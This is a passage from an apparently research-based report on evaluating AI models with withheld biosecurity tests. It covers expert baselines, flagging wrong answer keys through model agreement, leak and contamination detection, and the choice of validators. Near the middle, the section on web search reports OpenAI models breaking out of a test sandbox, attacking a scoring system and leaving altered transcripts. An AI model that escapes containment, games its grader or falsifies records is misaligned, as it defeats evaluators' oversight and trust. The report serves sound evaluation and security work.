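| VCT, second version, text-only questions | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| HPCT | About 31% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | About 33% | 59.3% |
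| World-Class Biology | About 14% | 47.9% |

On the HPCT and the molecular biology test, even the weakest of the 13 models beat the experts. Risk from the strongest closed models is no easier to rule out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls OpenAI's latest flagship "highly capable" across SecureBio's benchmarks and reports mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump.

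The human baseline was most useful while models scored close to it. In 2025, AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o beat 53% of the virologists and o3 beat 95%, which showed how quickly models were overtaking them. Once a model beats nearly everyone, its percentile can barely rise. A later model that scores ten points higher is better at the test, but the human scores can't show whether the gain makes it more dangerous.

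Beating the experts on a test also doesn't make a model a better virologist, because the questions have fixed answers and come with all the information their writers thought necessary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) warns that strong scores may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

Developers can still use the expert score to judge what people achieve with a model's help. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with access to mid-2025 AI models scored 28% on the VCT and 41% on the HPCT, above the experts on both. On the molecular biology test they scored 25%, below the experts' 33%. Developers want to know whether someone without training could use the model to do an expert's work, and this comparison comes closer to testing that. However, only ten novices took these tests, and they often did worse than the models alone.

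Another option is to use questions that can be scored without an expert knowing the answer. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exploratory OpenAI test called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. The answer key is based on the experimental results, so it doesn't depend on a question writer's opinion of the most likely answer. An experiment can still go wrong or be misread, and 21 results are too few to separate models of similar ability.

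For the older tests, the expert baseline gives almost no help with the questions that models still get wrong. The leading models on the HPCT, for example, are almost tied, which may be because they lack the same specialist knowledge or because many of the answer keys for the questions they miss are wrong. Experts who score about 31% on the test can't settle which by taking it again, so the test's owner would need people who have used the particular techniques.

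## Can disagreement among AI models point to a wrong key?

Few specialists can settle a disputed key, so the owner of a secret test has to choose which items to show them. One way is to pick items where several strong AI models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The owner often has the data already, because every test run produces a file of answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) presents software that searches such files for faults in the test itself.

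### How the method works

1. The owner puts every item to several strong models from different developers, several times each, without showing them the key.
2. It sets aside refusals and answers that the software can't read.
3. For each item, it finds the most common answer other than the key and calculates that answer's share of the remaining votes.
4. It flags items where the share passes a limit, such as half, and ranks them by how strongly the best models agree.
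5. It checks the top of the list against published sources.
6. It sends the unresolved items to an expert who has used the technique. The expert answers blind, then compares the key with the models' answer without knowing which is which.
7. It mixes in some unflagged items, so that the expert can't assume every item has a fault.

Suppose five models each answer the original PCR item four times. Thirteen answers are "primer-dimer", five are "contaminated reagent" and two are unreadable. "Primer-dimer" makes up 13 of the 18 readable answers, or 72%, so the item goes near the top of the list. The expert then notices that the question doesn't give the length of the band.

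Step 2 is easy to get wrong. An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' software filled in missing answers from the key, which hid most of the conflicts. Fixing this multiplied the number of unanimous conflicts by eleven.

Step 5 works best for published facts. As with FutureHouse's check of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), failing to find a source doesn't show that a key is wrong.

### What three audits found

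Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on 48,662 cybersecurity questions. They flagged a question if at least half the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it wasn't the key. This gave 1,140 flags. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, searching authoritative sources, then checked 998 of them:

- In 238 cases (23.8%), the key was wrong and the models were right.
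- In 653 cases (65.4%), the key was right.
- In 16 cases, both were wrong.
- In 91 cases, the sources didn't settle the matter.

One of the wrong keys gave the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes instead of 52. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models that took the tests, so it was partly checking its own answers. However, two people reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46.

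The physics audit described earlier had a much higher success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each of HLE's 202 text-only physics questions, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Reviewers blamed the question or its key in 86 cases, the grader in 4 and the model in 8. One key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer found that the question's author had made an arithmetic error in the last line.

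Some of the 86 questions had a missing assumption rather than a wrong key. The reviewers were physics PhD students who saw the key, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, so they weren't blind. They disagreed on 24 of the 84 questions that had two reviewers, and in 13 of those one reviewer blamed the model while the other blamed the benchmark. A third review settled each case. The true number could therefore be somewhat below 86, but it would take many mistaken reviews to change the overall conclusion.

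The clinical audit came closest to the procedure above. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a public test in which models calculate medical scores from patients' notes. GPT-4, an older model, had helped produce the answer keys.

In the first stage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed each of the 1,047 keys five times and flagged 279 of them in at least four reviews. A physician looked at seven of the flagged keys and agreed with the model on all seven. In the second stage, five runs of the same model calculated each score without the key. They reached a firm answer on 887 items, and 286 of those answers differed from the key.

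Three physicians then divided 50 of the most disputed items among themselves and answered them without seeing the key or the models' answer. Their answers matched the models' on 37 items and the key on 10.

| Audit | Questions | Flagged | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 48,662 | 1,140 | Key wrong and models right in 24% of the 998 checked |
| Physics | 202 | 98 | Question or key at fault in 88% |
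| Clinical calculation | 1,047 | 286 | Key differed from the physician's answer in 80% of the 50 most disputed |

### Precision and recall

The last column roughly measures precision, the share of flags that are real errors. An owner also needs to know the method's recall, the share of the test's errors that it flags. None of the three audits measured recall, because that requires thoroughly checking the unflagged items too.

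*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a related method in which models read the whole task, including the reference solution and the scoring script, and look for contradictions. In a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the 24 separate faults that experts had already identified, for less than $15. The experts may have missed other faults, so the true recall could be lower. The method suits tasks with many parts, such as long rubrics or code, but it shows the models the key, which may lead them to accept it too easily.

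### Why stronger models give better flags

When a key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on the right answer, which produces a real flag. When a key is right, they produce a false flag only if they agree on the same wrong answer. Better models do the first more often and the second less often. Roughly:

Precision = πa / (πa + (1 − π)(1 − a)s)

Here π is the share of keys that are wrong, a is the share of items on which the models agree on the right answer, and s is the share of the remaining items on which they agree on the same wrong answer. Recall is roughly equal to a. The table assumes a 100-item test with 10 wrong keys and s = 0.6.

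| Items on which models agree on the right answer | Real flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 27 | 16% |
| 70% | 7 | 16 | 30% |
| 90% | 9 | 5 | 63% |
| 97% | 10 | 2 | 86% |

This explains part of the difference between the cybersecurity and physics audits. The cybersecurity team's ten models included three small ones with about 8 billion parameters each, while the physics team used one of the strongest models available. But HLE's physics section also had far more faults, which raises precision whatever the model. Precision falls after an owner has corrected most of a test's keys. If only 2% are still wrong, even models that agree on the right answer 90% of the time give a precision of 23%.

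The 70% row is a reasonable guess for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), on which the best model that Reflection AI tested scored 61%. If 10 of its 100 keys are wrong and the model's answers matched none of those 10, the model was right on 68% of the correctly keyed items. An expert would then need to read about 23 items instead of 100, and would see seven of the ten wrong keys.

A blind answer from that expert would add a lot of evidence. Suppose the expert is right 80% of the time, and half of the expert's mistakes match the models'. If the expert independently gives the models' answer to a flagged item, the chance that the key is wrong rises from 30% to 77%.

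### Item statistics with models as test-takers

The owner can also apply the statistics that licensing exams use, with models in place of students. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, measured whether models that got one question right also tended to get the others right. A question that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is suspect, even if the models that missed it each gave a different answer.

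Reviewers checked the 50 questions that this method ranked as most suspicious in each of nine public tests. On the test where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had a real fault. Some faults were in the grading, such as a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that others had already cleaned up, the method led a reviewer to 16 more faulty questions.

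Precision rose when the pool included more models, a wider variety of them, and larger and newer ones. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Reflection AI's 13 models are far short of that, and they may also be too similar in ability, since all scored between 48.3% and 61% on the HPCT. Adding some older, weaker models could help. SecureBio, which has tested models for several labs, may have enough stored results to try it.

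The method also assumes that a test measures one ability. A model could be excellent at virology but poor at reading photographs, so a sound image question in the Virology Capabilities Test might correlate weakly with the text questions. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that AI tests often strain such assumptions because they mix item types and have patchy data. The owner could reduce the problem by analysing image and text questions separately, though each group would be smaller.

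### Models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who learned separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

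Part of that agreement may come from MMLU's own wrong keys. If two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, they count as making the same mistake. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions have an error, so for a model that scores 90%, more than half of the recorded mistakes could be on faulty questions. This would also help explain why the best models seem to agree most.

But shared mistakes also appear where the right answer isn't in doubt. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models to judge simple claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They give a formula for how often two models are wrong together, which for two equally accurate models becomes:

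P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is each model's chance of being wrong, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if they err independently. For written answers, the average ρ was 0.25.

The formula suits multiple-response tests, where a model judges each statement true or false. By the earlier estimate, the best open-weight model on the virology test judges about 92% of statements correctly. Suppose two such models judge 1,000 statements, ten of which have the wrong key, and the owner flags every statement where both models disagree with the key. If the models' errors are independent, the owner would flag about 15 statements, and about 57% of those would have a wrong key. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the owner would flag about 33 statements, and only about 26% would have a wrong key, but that is still far fewer statements to check than all 1,000.

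Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. An owner ranking flags should therefore give the strongest models extra weight instead of counting every vote equally.

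Models from different families can still accept the same false claims. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the activity. Using more accurate models made a bigger difference than mixing families.

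Running one model repeatedly filters out random errors, but not mistakes the model makes every time. One HLE physics question asked for the sum of three numbers. In each of four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found all three correctly but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six questions on which four models agreed and the grader marked them wrong. In two, the models had given the keyed answer in different words or punctuation. In the other four, they had made the same assumption or omission. In one of these, all four models gave a reaction's energy per mole, while the key gave it per gram. If the question didn't specify the unit, a reviewer could reasonably call that a fault in the item, so even an apparent shared mistake can be worth an expert's review.

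The test's owner can detect some shared mistakes without an expert. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models both each claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "larger" and "smaller" must be wrong about one of them, so the owner can discard its vote. This doesn't catch a model whose answers are consistent but wrong.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that none of 130 questions from GPQA Diamond was missed by all 52 models. This is only weak evidence that the keys are correct, because with four options and 52 models, at least one model will often match even a wrong key by luck.

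### Could keys drift towards the models' answers?

Using models to correct a test and then using that test to measure models is circular. The danger is greatest if reviewers see a fluent explanation of the models' answer before forming their own view.

In the 70% row of the earlier table, 7 flags are real and 16 are false. If a reviewer accepts all the real flags but is also wrongly persuaded by a quarter of the false ones, the owner corrects 7 keys and makes 4 correct keys wrong, so the number of wrong keys falls only from 10 to 7. The models' scores rise by 11 points, but 4 of those points come from matching the newly wrong keys. A later, better model that answers those four items correctly would lose marks.

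The models' answer shouldn't replace the key automatically, because in the clinical audit it didn't match the physician's on 13 of the 50 most disputed items. Step 6 reduces the risk of a wrong replacement by having the expert answer first and then compare two unlabelled answers. The owner can also ask for evidence that doesn't come from a model, such as a lab record, and avoid flagging items with the model it plans to evaluate. Experts should make the final decision, as they did in Zhai and colleagues' audit of HLE.

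A less obvious bias comes from wrong keys that models match. If most models had answered "contaminated reagent" to the original PCR item, the item would not have been flagged. An owner who checks only flagged items will correct the errors that lower models' scores and leave the ones that raise them. Checking a random sample of unflagged items helps to show how large this bias is and gives a rough estimate of recall.

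### Refusals

Models often refuse hazardous questions, so the most dangerous items may get the fewest usable answers. If the software counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the physics team's rule of flagging every item the model always fails would flag these items without evidence that their keys are wrong. If it ignores refusals, the vote may depend on only one or two models.

Degtiarev and colleagues leave unreadable answers out of the vote and report how the results change when they remove each model. An owner could also require a minimum number of answers per item and list the items that fall short, so that experts check them even if they aren't flagged. A developer could also use a version of its model without the usual refusals, like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss.

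### Keeping the items private

Sending a hazardous item to a commercial AI service gives the company a copy, which may stay in its query logs. Reusing answers from past test runs avoids new exposure. The test's owner can compare those answers with the keys on its own computer, without sending the keys to anyone. A developer can also run its own models in-house, though they will probably make some of the same mistakes.

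For new runs, the owner can use open-weight models on a computer with no internet connection, which gives the best protection, but these models are somewhat less capable. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* tested three open-weight models on its corrected physics sets. The last column gives the precision calculated with each model's CritPt score as *a*, again assuming that 10% of the keys are wrong.

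| Model | HLE physics | CMT-Benchmark | CritPt | Estimated precision on items like CritPt's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 79% | 87% | 88% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 84% | 67% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51% | 61% | 40% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 39% | 55% | 28% | 7% |

The best open-weight model is nearly as good as GPT-5.6 Sol on two of the sets but falls well behind on the hardest. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash had web search, which an offline computer can't provide, so they could score lower offline. Qwen3.8-27B had no tools and is small enough to run on a good workstation, but about 13 of every 14 of its flags would be false. An owner without the hardware for a large model might do better to send every item straight to an expert.

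With no-retention access, a commercial provider runs its best model and agrees not to store the questions or answers. This keeps most of the capability, but the owner must trust the provider's promise, and safety filters may still block the most hazardous items. A sensible compromise is to use no-retention access for routine items, like those in the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, and offline models for the dangerous ones.

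### Has anyone checked a withheld biology test this way?

No owner of a withheld biology test is publicly known to have done a full check of this kind. SecureBio came closest when it noticed a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from its experts' keys. It hasn't published a flagging rule, the number of flags or the share that turned out to be real errors.

The best precedent is the AI-assisted review of FrontierMath described earlier, because Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of the 338 problems private. Even if every early flag was correct, the review first flagged only about four-fifths of the problems that the final update changed, though some of the later changes may have been for smaller faults.

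A biology test would be harder to check than FrontierMath, because a mathematician can verify a proposed correction on paper, while a biologist may need to have done the experiment. But listing the suspicious items would take little work. SecureBio and the developers that own private tests already have the keys and many models' answers, so they could produce a first list without showing any items to anyone new.

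## Can an item leak if it was never published, and how would anyone know?

An unpublished item can leak, possibly the first time someone tests a model with it, because the company that runs the model may keep a copy of every question. Authors, validators and developers handle other copies. A later model could learn from any of these copies.

### How an unpublished item reaches a model

| Route | What a model could learn from |
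|---|---|
| A company keeps the queries from a test and trains on them | The question and options, without the key |
| A developer receives its own copy of the test, which slips into its training data | The questions, keys and any canary string, probably in their original order |
| The author reuses their own material | The same problem in a handout, talk or thesis |
| The author takes an image or protocol from a paper | The source, perhaps with an explanation |
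| A validator or baseline expert pastes the item into a chatbot | The question, and the key if that person has seen it |
| The model searches the web during the test | Whatever is online that day |

The first route is hard to avoid. Phan and colleagues screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so those companies' servers received the questions before any human reviewer did.

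A question can help a company's next model even without its answer key. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on test questions with answers written by a stronger model. Its average score on six tests was 8.8 points higher than after similar training without those questions. The gain would probably be smaller on the hardest biology tests, because the stronger model would get many answers wrong. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment, GPT-5.5 missed about a third of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT).

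Authors can leak items without realising it. A biologist who was once puzzled by the band in the PCR item may have asked about it on a forum or put the gel in a slide deck. If an author takes a photograph from a paper, the photograph's original caption may give the answer. The owner can reduce this risk by asking authors where else they have used the material, but this only works if the authors remember.

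### A leaked item or a learned fact?

A model trained on thousands of pages about PCR will learn that a band in an empty control suggests contamination, which will also help it answer many similar questions. A model trained on the PCR item and its key will get the same mark on that item but may not be able to answer similar ones.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, separate the two cases by asking whether keeping the item private would have prevented the exposure. They describe five types of contamination:

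- **Direct:** the item itself was in the training data, perhaps reworded or translated.
- **Derivative:** the training data included the document from which the author wrote the item.
- **Temporal:** the answer became public after the author wrote the item but before the model's training ended.
- **Distributional:** the item is new, but it follows such a familiar pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
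- **Acquired:** the model found the answer during the test.

Keeping a test private prevents only leaks of the items themselves. An item based on a published case report is exposed from the day its author writes it, because the report is already public.

Whether earlier exposure matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues count it as contamination only if it lets a model score without the claimed ability. If the test measures whether a model can supply a hazardous fact, it doesn't matter that the model learned the fact from a paper, because it could still pass the fact on to an attacker. Exposure does matter in a test of troubleshooting, because a model that answers from memory of the paper may fail on the next unfamiliar problem.

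Items also become less useful as their subject matter enters the literature. OpenAI's Bio-Probe uses unpublished experimental results, and its questions will lose their value once the academics publish those results. Tests of web research show a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp test with its search tools switched off.

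For Angulo and colleagues, two outside coders checked 41 model reports and evaluation papers against the five types and found none that addressed all five. The coders often disagreed about individual documents, so the audit's more detailed percentages are less reliable.

### Web search during a test

A model with web access can find an answer that was never in its training data. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In one case, an agent discarded its own calculation and used the answer it had found.

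Blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. There were few of these questions, so the total score changed little. But anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload a copy elsewhere, and a single upload could expose every item in a private test.

Medical exam questions are much easier to find. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in an older medical test, and that it then got over 95% of those questions right. They also looked for cases where the agent found the source article or the question's wording without the answer. An agent can also find the source article for a withheld item if the item's author worked from a published paper.

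HLE's organisers looked for searchable questions by comparing models with and without web search. If a model answered a question correctly only with search, a person checked the question, and the organisers removed it if the answer was easy to find. Phan and colleagues report that models' scores were similar before and after this step. The same check is riskier for a secret test, because each search may send part of the question to another company.

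Turning search off prevents this kind of leak, but a real attacker would have a search engine, so the result could understate the danger. For less hazardous items, it is better to run the test with and without search and read the logs of every search and page visited. For the most dangerous items, the owner could give the model an offline collection of papers.

Logs may not be enough for the most capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI first reported that the models had reached an answer key, but an independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, according to Angulo and colleagues. An owner therefore needs a record of network traffic that the model can't edit.

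### SecureBio's controls

Besides the held-out sets, canary strings and withheld solutions mentioned earlier, SecureBio's 2026 statement of practice sets out these protections:

- It regularly compares models' scores on the held-out items with their scores on the others.
- It looks for tasks that have leaked onto the public web.
- It reports only summary scores, so that the developer can't identify particular tasks and train for them.
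- It forbids developers to train on any part of its tests.

The last rule depends on the developer keeping its promise. Withholding the solutions and item-level scores gives some protection if the developer breaks that promise, but a determined developer could still have its own experts answer the questions.

These controls also make errors in the answer key harder to find. A developer that sees only an overall score, such as 61%, can't tell when its model is repeatedly marked wrong for a well-supported answer, so SecureBio has to look for those cases itself.

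Searching the web for leaked tasks also has limits. Searching for the canary string is safe but misses copies without it. Searching for a distinctive phrase can find those copies but reveals the phrase to the search engine. Neither search can find tasks in a company's query logs.

### Comparing shared and held-out items

If a model has seen the shared items but not the held-out ones, it should do better on the shared ones. The difficulty is that two sets of questions will give different scores anyway. If both sets are equally hard, the standard error of the gap is:

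SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the model's usual score, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of shared and held-out items. With 250 shared items, 50 held-out items and scores near 60%, the standard error is 7.6 points. About 95% of gaps due to chance will be smaller than 1.96 times that, or 15 points. If a model scored 70% on the shared items and 57% on the held-out ones, the 13-point gap would not be good evidence of a leak.

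The table shows how large a leak must be to produce a noticeable gap, assuming the model gets every leaked item right and 60% of the others.

| Shared items | Held-out items | Gap needed | Share of shared items that must leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 24 points | 60% |
| 250 | 50 | 15 points | 37% |
| 150 | 150 | 11 points | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 points | 11% |

The owner would miss even a leak of the size in the last column about half the time, because chance could shrink the gap. With 250 shared and 50 held-out items, more than half of the shared items would have to leak for the owner to have an 80% chance of noticing. A leak of 25 items would raise the model's score on the shared set by four points, which could carry it over a safety threshold, and this check would probably miss the leak.

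Running the same items again doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points, from at least ten runs. That margin seems to cover only the variation between runs. A different set of 322 equally hard questions could easily have given a score five points higher or lower.

Results from other models help more. If the held-out items are harder, models trained before the test existed will show a gap too, and the owner can subtract it. If those models' results explained half the variation between items, the gap needed in the 250-and-50 example would fall from 15 points to about 10.5.

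A leak can also raise the held-out score, in which case the gap understates the leak. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on near-copies of some items can improve a model's results on other items from the same test. Some of that improvement may be real skill, but it may not extend beyond questions written in the same style.

Each comparison on a closed model sends the held-out questions to the company that runs it. After several rounds, those questions may be no more secret from that company than the shared ones. An owner could split the held-out set into batches and use each with only one company, but each batch would then be too small to detect much.

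### Canary strings

A canary string helps the owner find stray copies and lets developers filter test files out of their training data. The string is long and random, so if a model can reproduce it, the model's training data almost certainly included a document containing it.

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests from 2022. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, models including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have reproduced it. This doesn't prove that they trained on the test questions, because people also put the string in blog posts and discussions about the test. Other test builders have also put it in their own tests, which makes it even harder to tell which file a model saw.

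Dave Orr of Google has said that the company filters out test questions by searching for their text rather than for a canary string. This can catch copies that lack the string. But to filter out a secret test this way, Google would need the questions, which the owner is trying to protect.

A model's failure to reproduce the string is weak evidence that the items have not leaked. The string is normally in the test file but not in the question sent to the model, so it would be missing from query logs. It would also be missing from a photograph of the screen or an item pasted into a chatbot.

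The owner can put a different canary string in each recipient's copy. If a string turns up later, the owner knows whose copy to investigate.

### Does the model prefer the original order?

A model trained on a test file may remember the order of the questions as well as their content. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) used this to build a test for leaks:

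1. Put the items in random order before sharing the file.
2. Measure how probable the model finds the whole text in that order.
3. Shuffle the items many times and measure the probability of each new version.
4. Check whether the original order is more probable than the shuffled ones.

If k of m shuffled versions are more probable than the original, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). With 99 shuffles and none more probable, the p-value is 0.01, meaning a model that had never seen the file would give such a result only 1% of the time. A faster version of the test shuffles items within small groups and combines the results.

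Oren and colleagues tested the method by training a model on sets of about 1,000 items. The method reliably detected sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, and sometimes those that appeared only twice. They found little evidence of contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the method to several 7-billion-parameter models with multilingual test sets and flagged all but one of the models. The results may differ because the test sets did, but some of the flags could be false alarms if the items weren't originally in random order.

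The method has three drawbacks for withheld biology tests. The tests have far fewer than 1,000 items, the leaked copy has to keep the items in their original order, and the owner needs the model's probabilities for the text, which many commercial services don't provide. The method would work best for a developer that suspects a whole file entered its own training data.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is used to estimate whether a model was trained on a particular text. Most methods rely on models assigning higher probability to text they were trained on. Some use the average probability of the words, some use only the least likely words, and others compare the model's probabilities with a second model's.

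Researchers measure these methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen seen item above an unseen one. Random guessing scores 50%. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten methods on small models they had deliberately contaminated. At first, several of the simpler methods scored about 73%, and one that uses a comparison model scored 89%.

They then gave the contaminated model more training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. All the detection methods became less accurate, but the contaminated model still averaged 45.6% on the six tests, compared with 40.5% for one that had never seen the questions. When the team instead contaminated a finished reasoning model in its last stage of training, most of the methods did little better than guessing.

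Today's leading models go through far more reinforcement learning than the models in that experiment, so a negative result from membership inference is weak evidence that an item hasn't leaked. A strong signal is still worth investigating if the comparison items are equally hard and have the same authors and style.

### Masked and altered items

Another check needs only the model's ordinary answers. The owner shows the model the question and some of the options, then asks it to supply a missing wrong option. A biologist could work out the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one, so a close match suggests that the model has memorized the item.

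*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes running this check on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models correctly guessed the missing options much more often on public tests than on newly generated ones. Some matches on the new tests may have come from predictable patterns in the options. In the PCR item, any biologist might suggest "primer-dimer", so only unusual wording would count as evidence of a leak.

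This check suits the query-log route, because the logs contain the wrong options even though they lack the answer key. However, it requires sending the items out again, and models may refuse to answer the hazardous ones.

The owner can also change the items and see whether the score drops. Rewording detects a model that has memorised only the exact text, but not one that can still match the reworded question to the leaked answer. A better test is to change a detail that reverses the correct answer, such as the length of the band in the PCR item. A model that answers "contaminated reagent" for both lengths is probably repeating a memorised answer, or has missed the change.

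Altered items can reveal smaller leaks than a held-out set can, because each altered item is compared with its own original. If a model took 250 items in both forms and got 20 right only in the original form and 8 right only in the altered form, its score would be just 4.8 percentage points lower on the altered items. But chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 4% of the time.

But an altered item is a new item, so an expert has to confirm that the change has the intended effect on the key and doesn't make the question harder. Checking 250 altered items could therefore take as much work as checking the original 250. Angulo and colleagues also recommend deciding before scoring which kinds of changes to make, so that nobody can pick the ones that give a convenient result.

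### Hashed keys and retired items

A test's owner could let anyone run it without revealing the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions with hashed answers. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code that nobody can feasibly reverse. Anyone can check an answer by hashing it and comparing the codes, but they have to guess if they don't already know it.

The procedure includes a form of blinded re-answering. Each expert writes questions and hashes the answers. A coordinator sends the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and return only hashes. The coordinator, who never sees an answer key, keeps a question if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree.

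"Contaminated reagent" and "contaminated reagents" have completely different hashes, so the coordinator would see a disagreement and couldn't tell that the answers differed only by a plural. The method therefore works only for short answers with one standard form, such as the name of a chemical, and not for rubrics.

It also needs answers that are hard to guess. Bricman suggests a hash function slow enough to take about a minute per guess on one processor core. But a multiple-response item with ten statements has only 1,023 possible non-empty answers, so a single core could try them all in about 17 hours. For other formats, an attacker could speed up the search by using a language model to list the most likely answers first.

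Hashing the answer key leaves the questions public, which may draw attention to dangerous topics, and a developer can still misreport its score. Hashed keys could be useful for harmless items with exact answers, but they are poorly suited to most of the biology tests described here.

It is simpler for the owner to retire each item after one round of testing and replace it before a model trained on that round's logs can take the test. A pool of 300 items that lost 50 after each assessment would last for six assessments. New items may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the owner would need to keep some items in use to compare models over time, and those would be the most exposed. Every replacement also needs an author and at least two validators.

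### Every validator is another possible leak

Adding validators makes a wrong key easier to find and a leak more likely. Suppose each validator has a 2% chance of leaking the items they see, perhaps by asking a chatbot for help. This figure is invented, but it shows how quickly the risk grows:

| Validators who see each item | Chance that the item leaks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 43 | 58% |

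By the earlier calculation, reliable item statistics require 43 experts per item. But two validators who independently agree on a different answer can provide strong evidence that the key is wrong, while exposing the item to far fewer people. For hazardous items, it makes sense to start with two validators and add a third only when there is a dispute.

Dividing the items among more people limits how many any one person can expose. If two validators each check all 100 items, a careless one can expose the whole test, but if ten validators each check 20, a careless one can expose only 20. The figures in the table don't change as long as the same number of people see each item.

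The supervised computers suggested earlier for expert baselines would also lower the risk of a leak from each validator, especially if they block file transfer. Validators should still have access to papers and reference books, because without them they will reject more correct answer keys. Supervision can't stop someone from remembering a hazardous answer and repeating it later, and no test of a model would reveal that leak.

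## Who can be trusted to check the items, and do they share the same blind spots?

Every extra validator adds a risk of leaks, so the test's owner will want only two or three people to see each hazardous item. Those people need to know the method, keep it secret and have nothing to gain from the result. Few biologists meet all three conditions, and those who do often have similar training and employers, so they may make the same mistakes.

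### What a validator needs

Skill in the exact method is probably the hardest requirement to meet. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, only a handful of specialists in the world have the niche knowledge that the World-Class Biology test covers. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with human experts on that test, the only expert the model didn't outscore had answered two questions, both from their own field. Two answers are weak evidence about the model, but they show that one specialist can check only a small part of such a test.

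Validators also have to keep the items secret, so they can't publish what they learn, mention it in a talk or ask a colleague for a second opinion. Academics mostly get credit for work that other people can read, so checking secret items does little for their careers.

A validator should have no stake in the result. That rules out the item's author, the staff of the organisation that licenses the test and the employees of any developer whose model will be tested. In a small field, many of the remaining experts have advised one of these organisations or would like to.

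Some government work requires a security clearance as well, which can take months and usually goes only to citizens.

These requirements make the pool of checkers smaller and less varied. Requiring a clearance, for example, excludes most foreigners and favours people who have already worked for the same government.

### How many people qualify?

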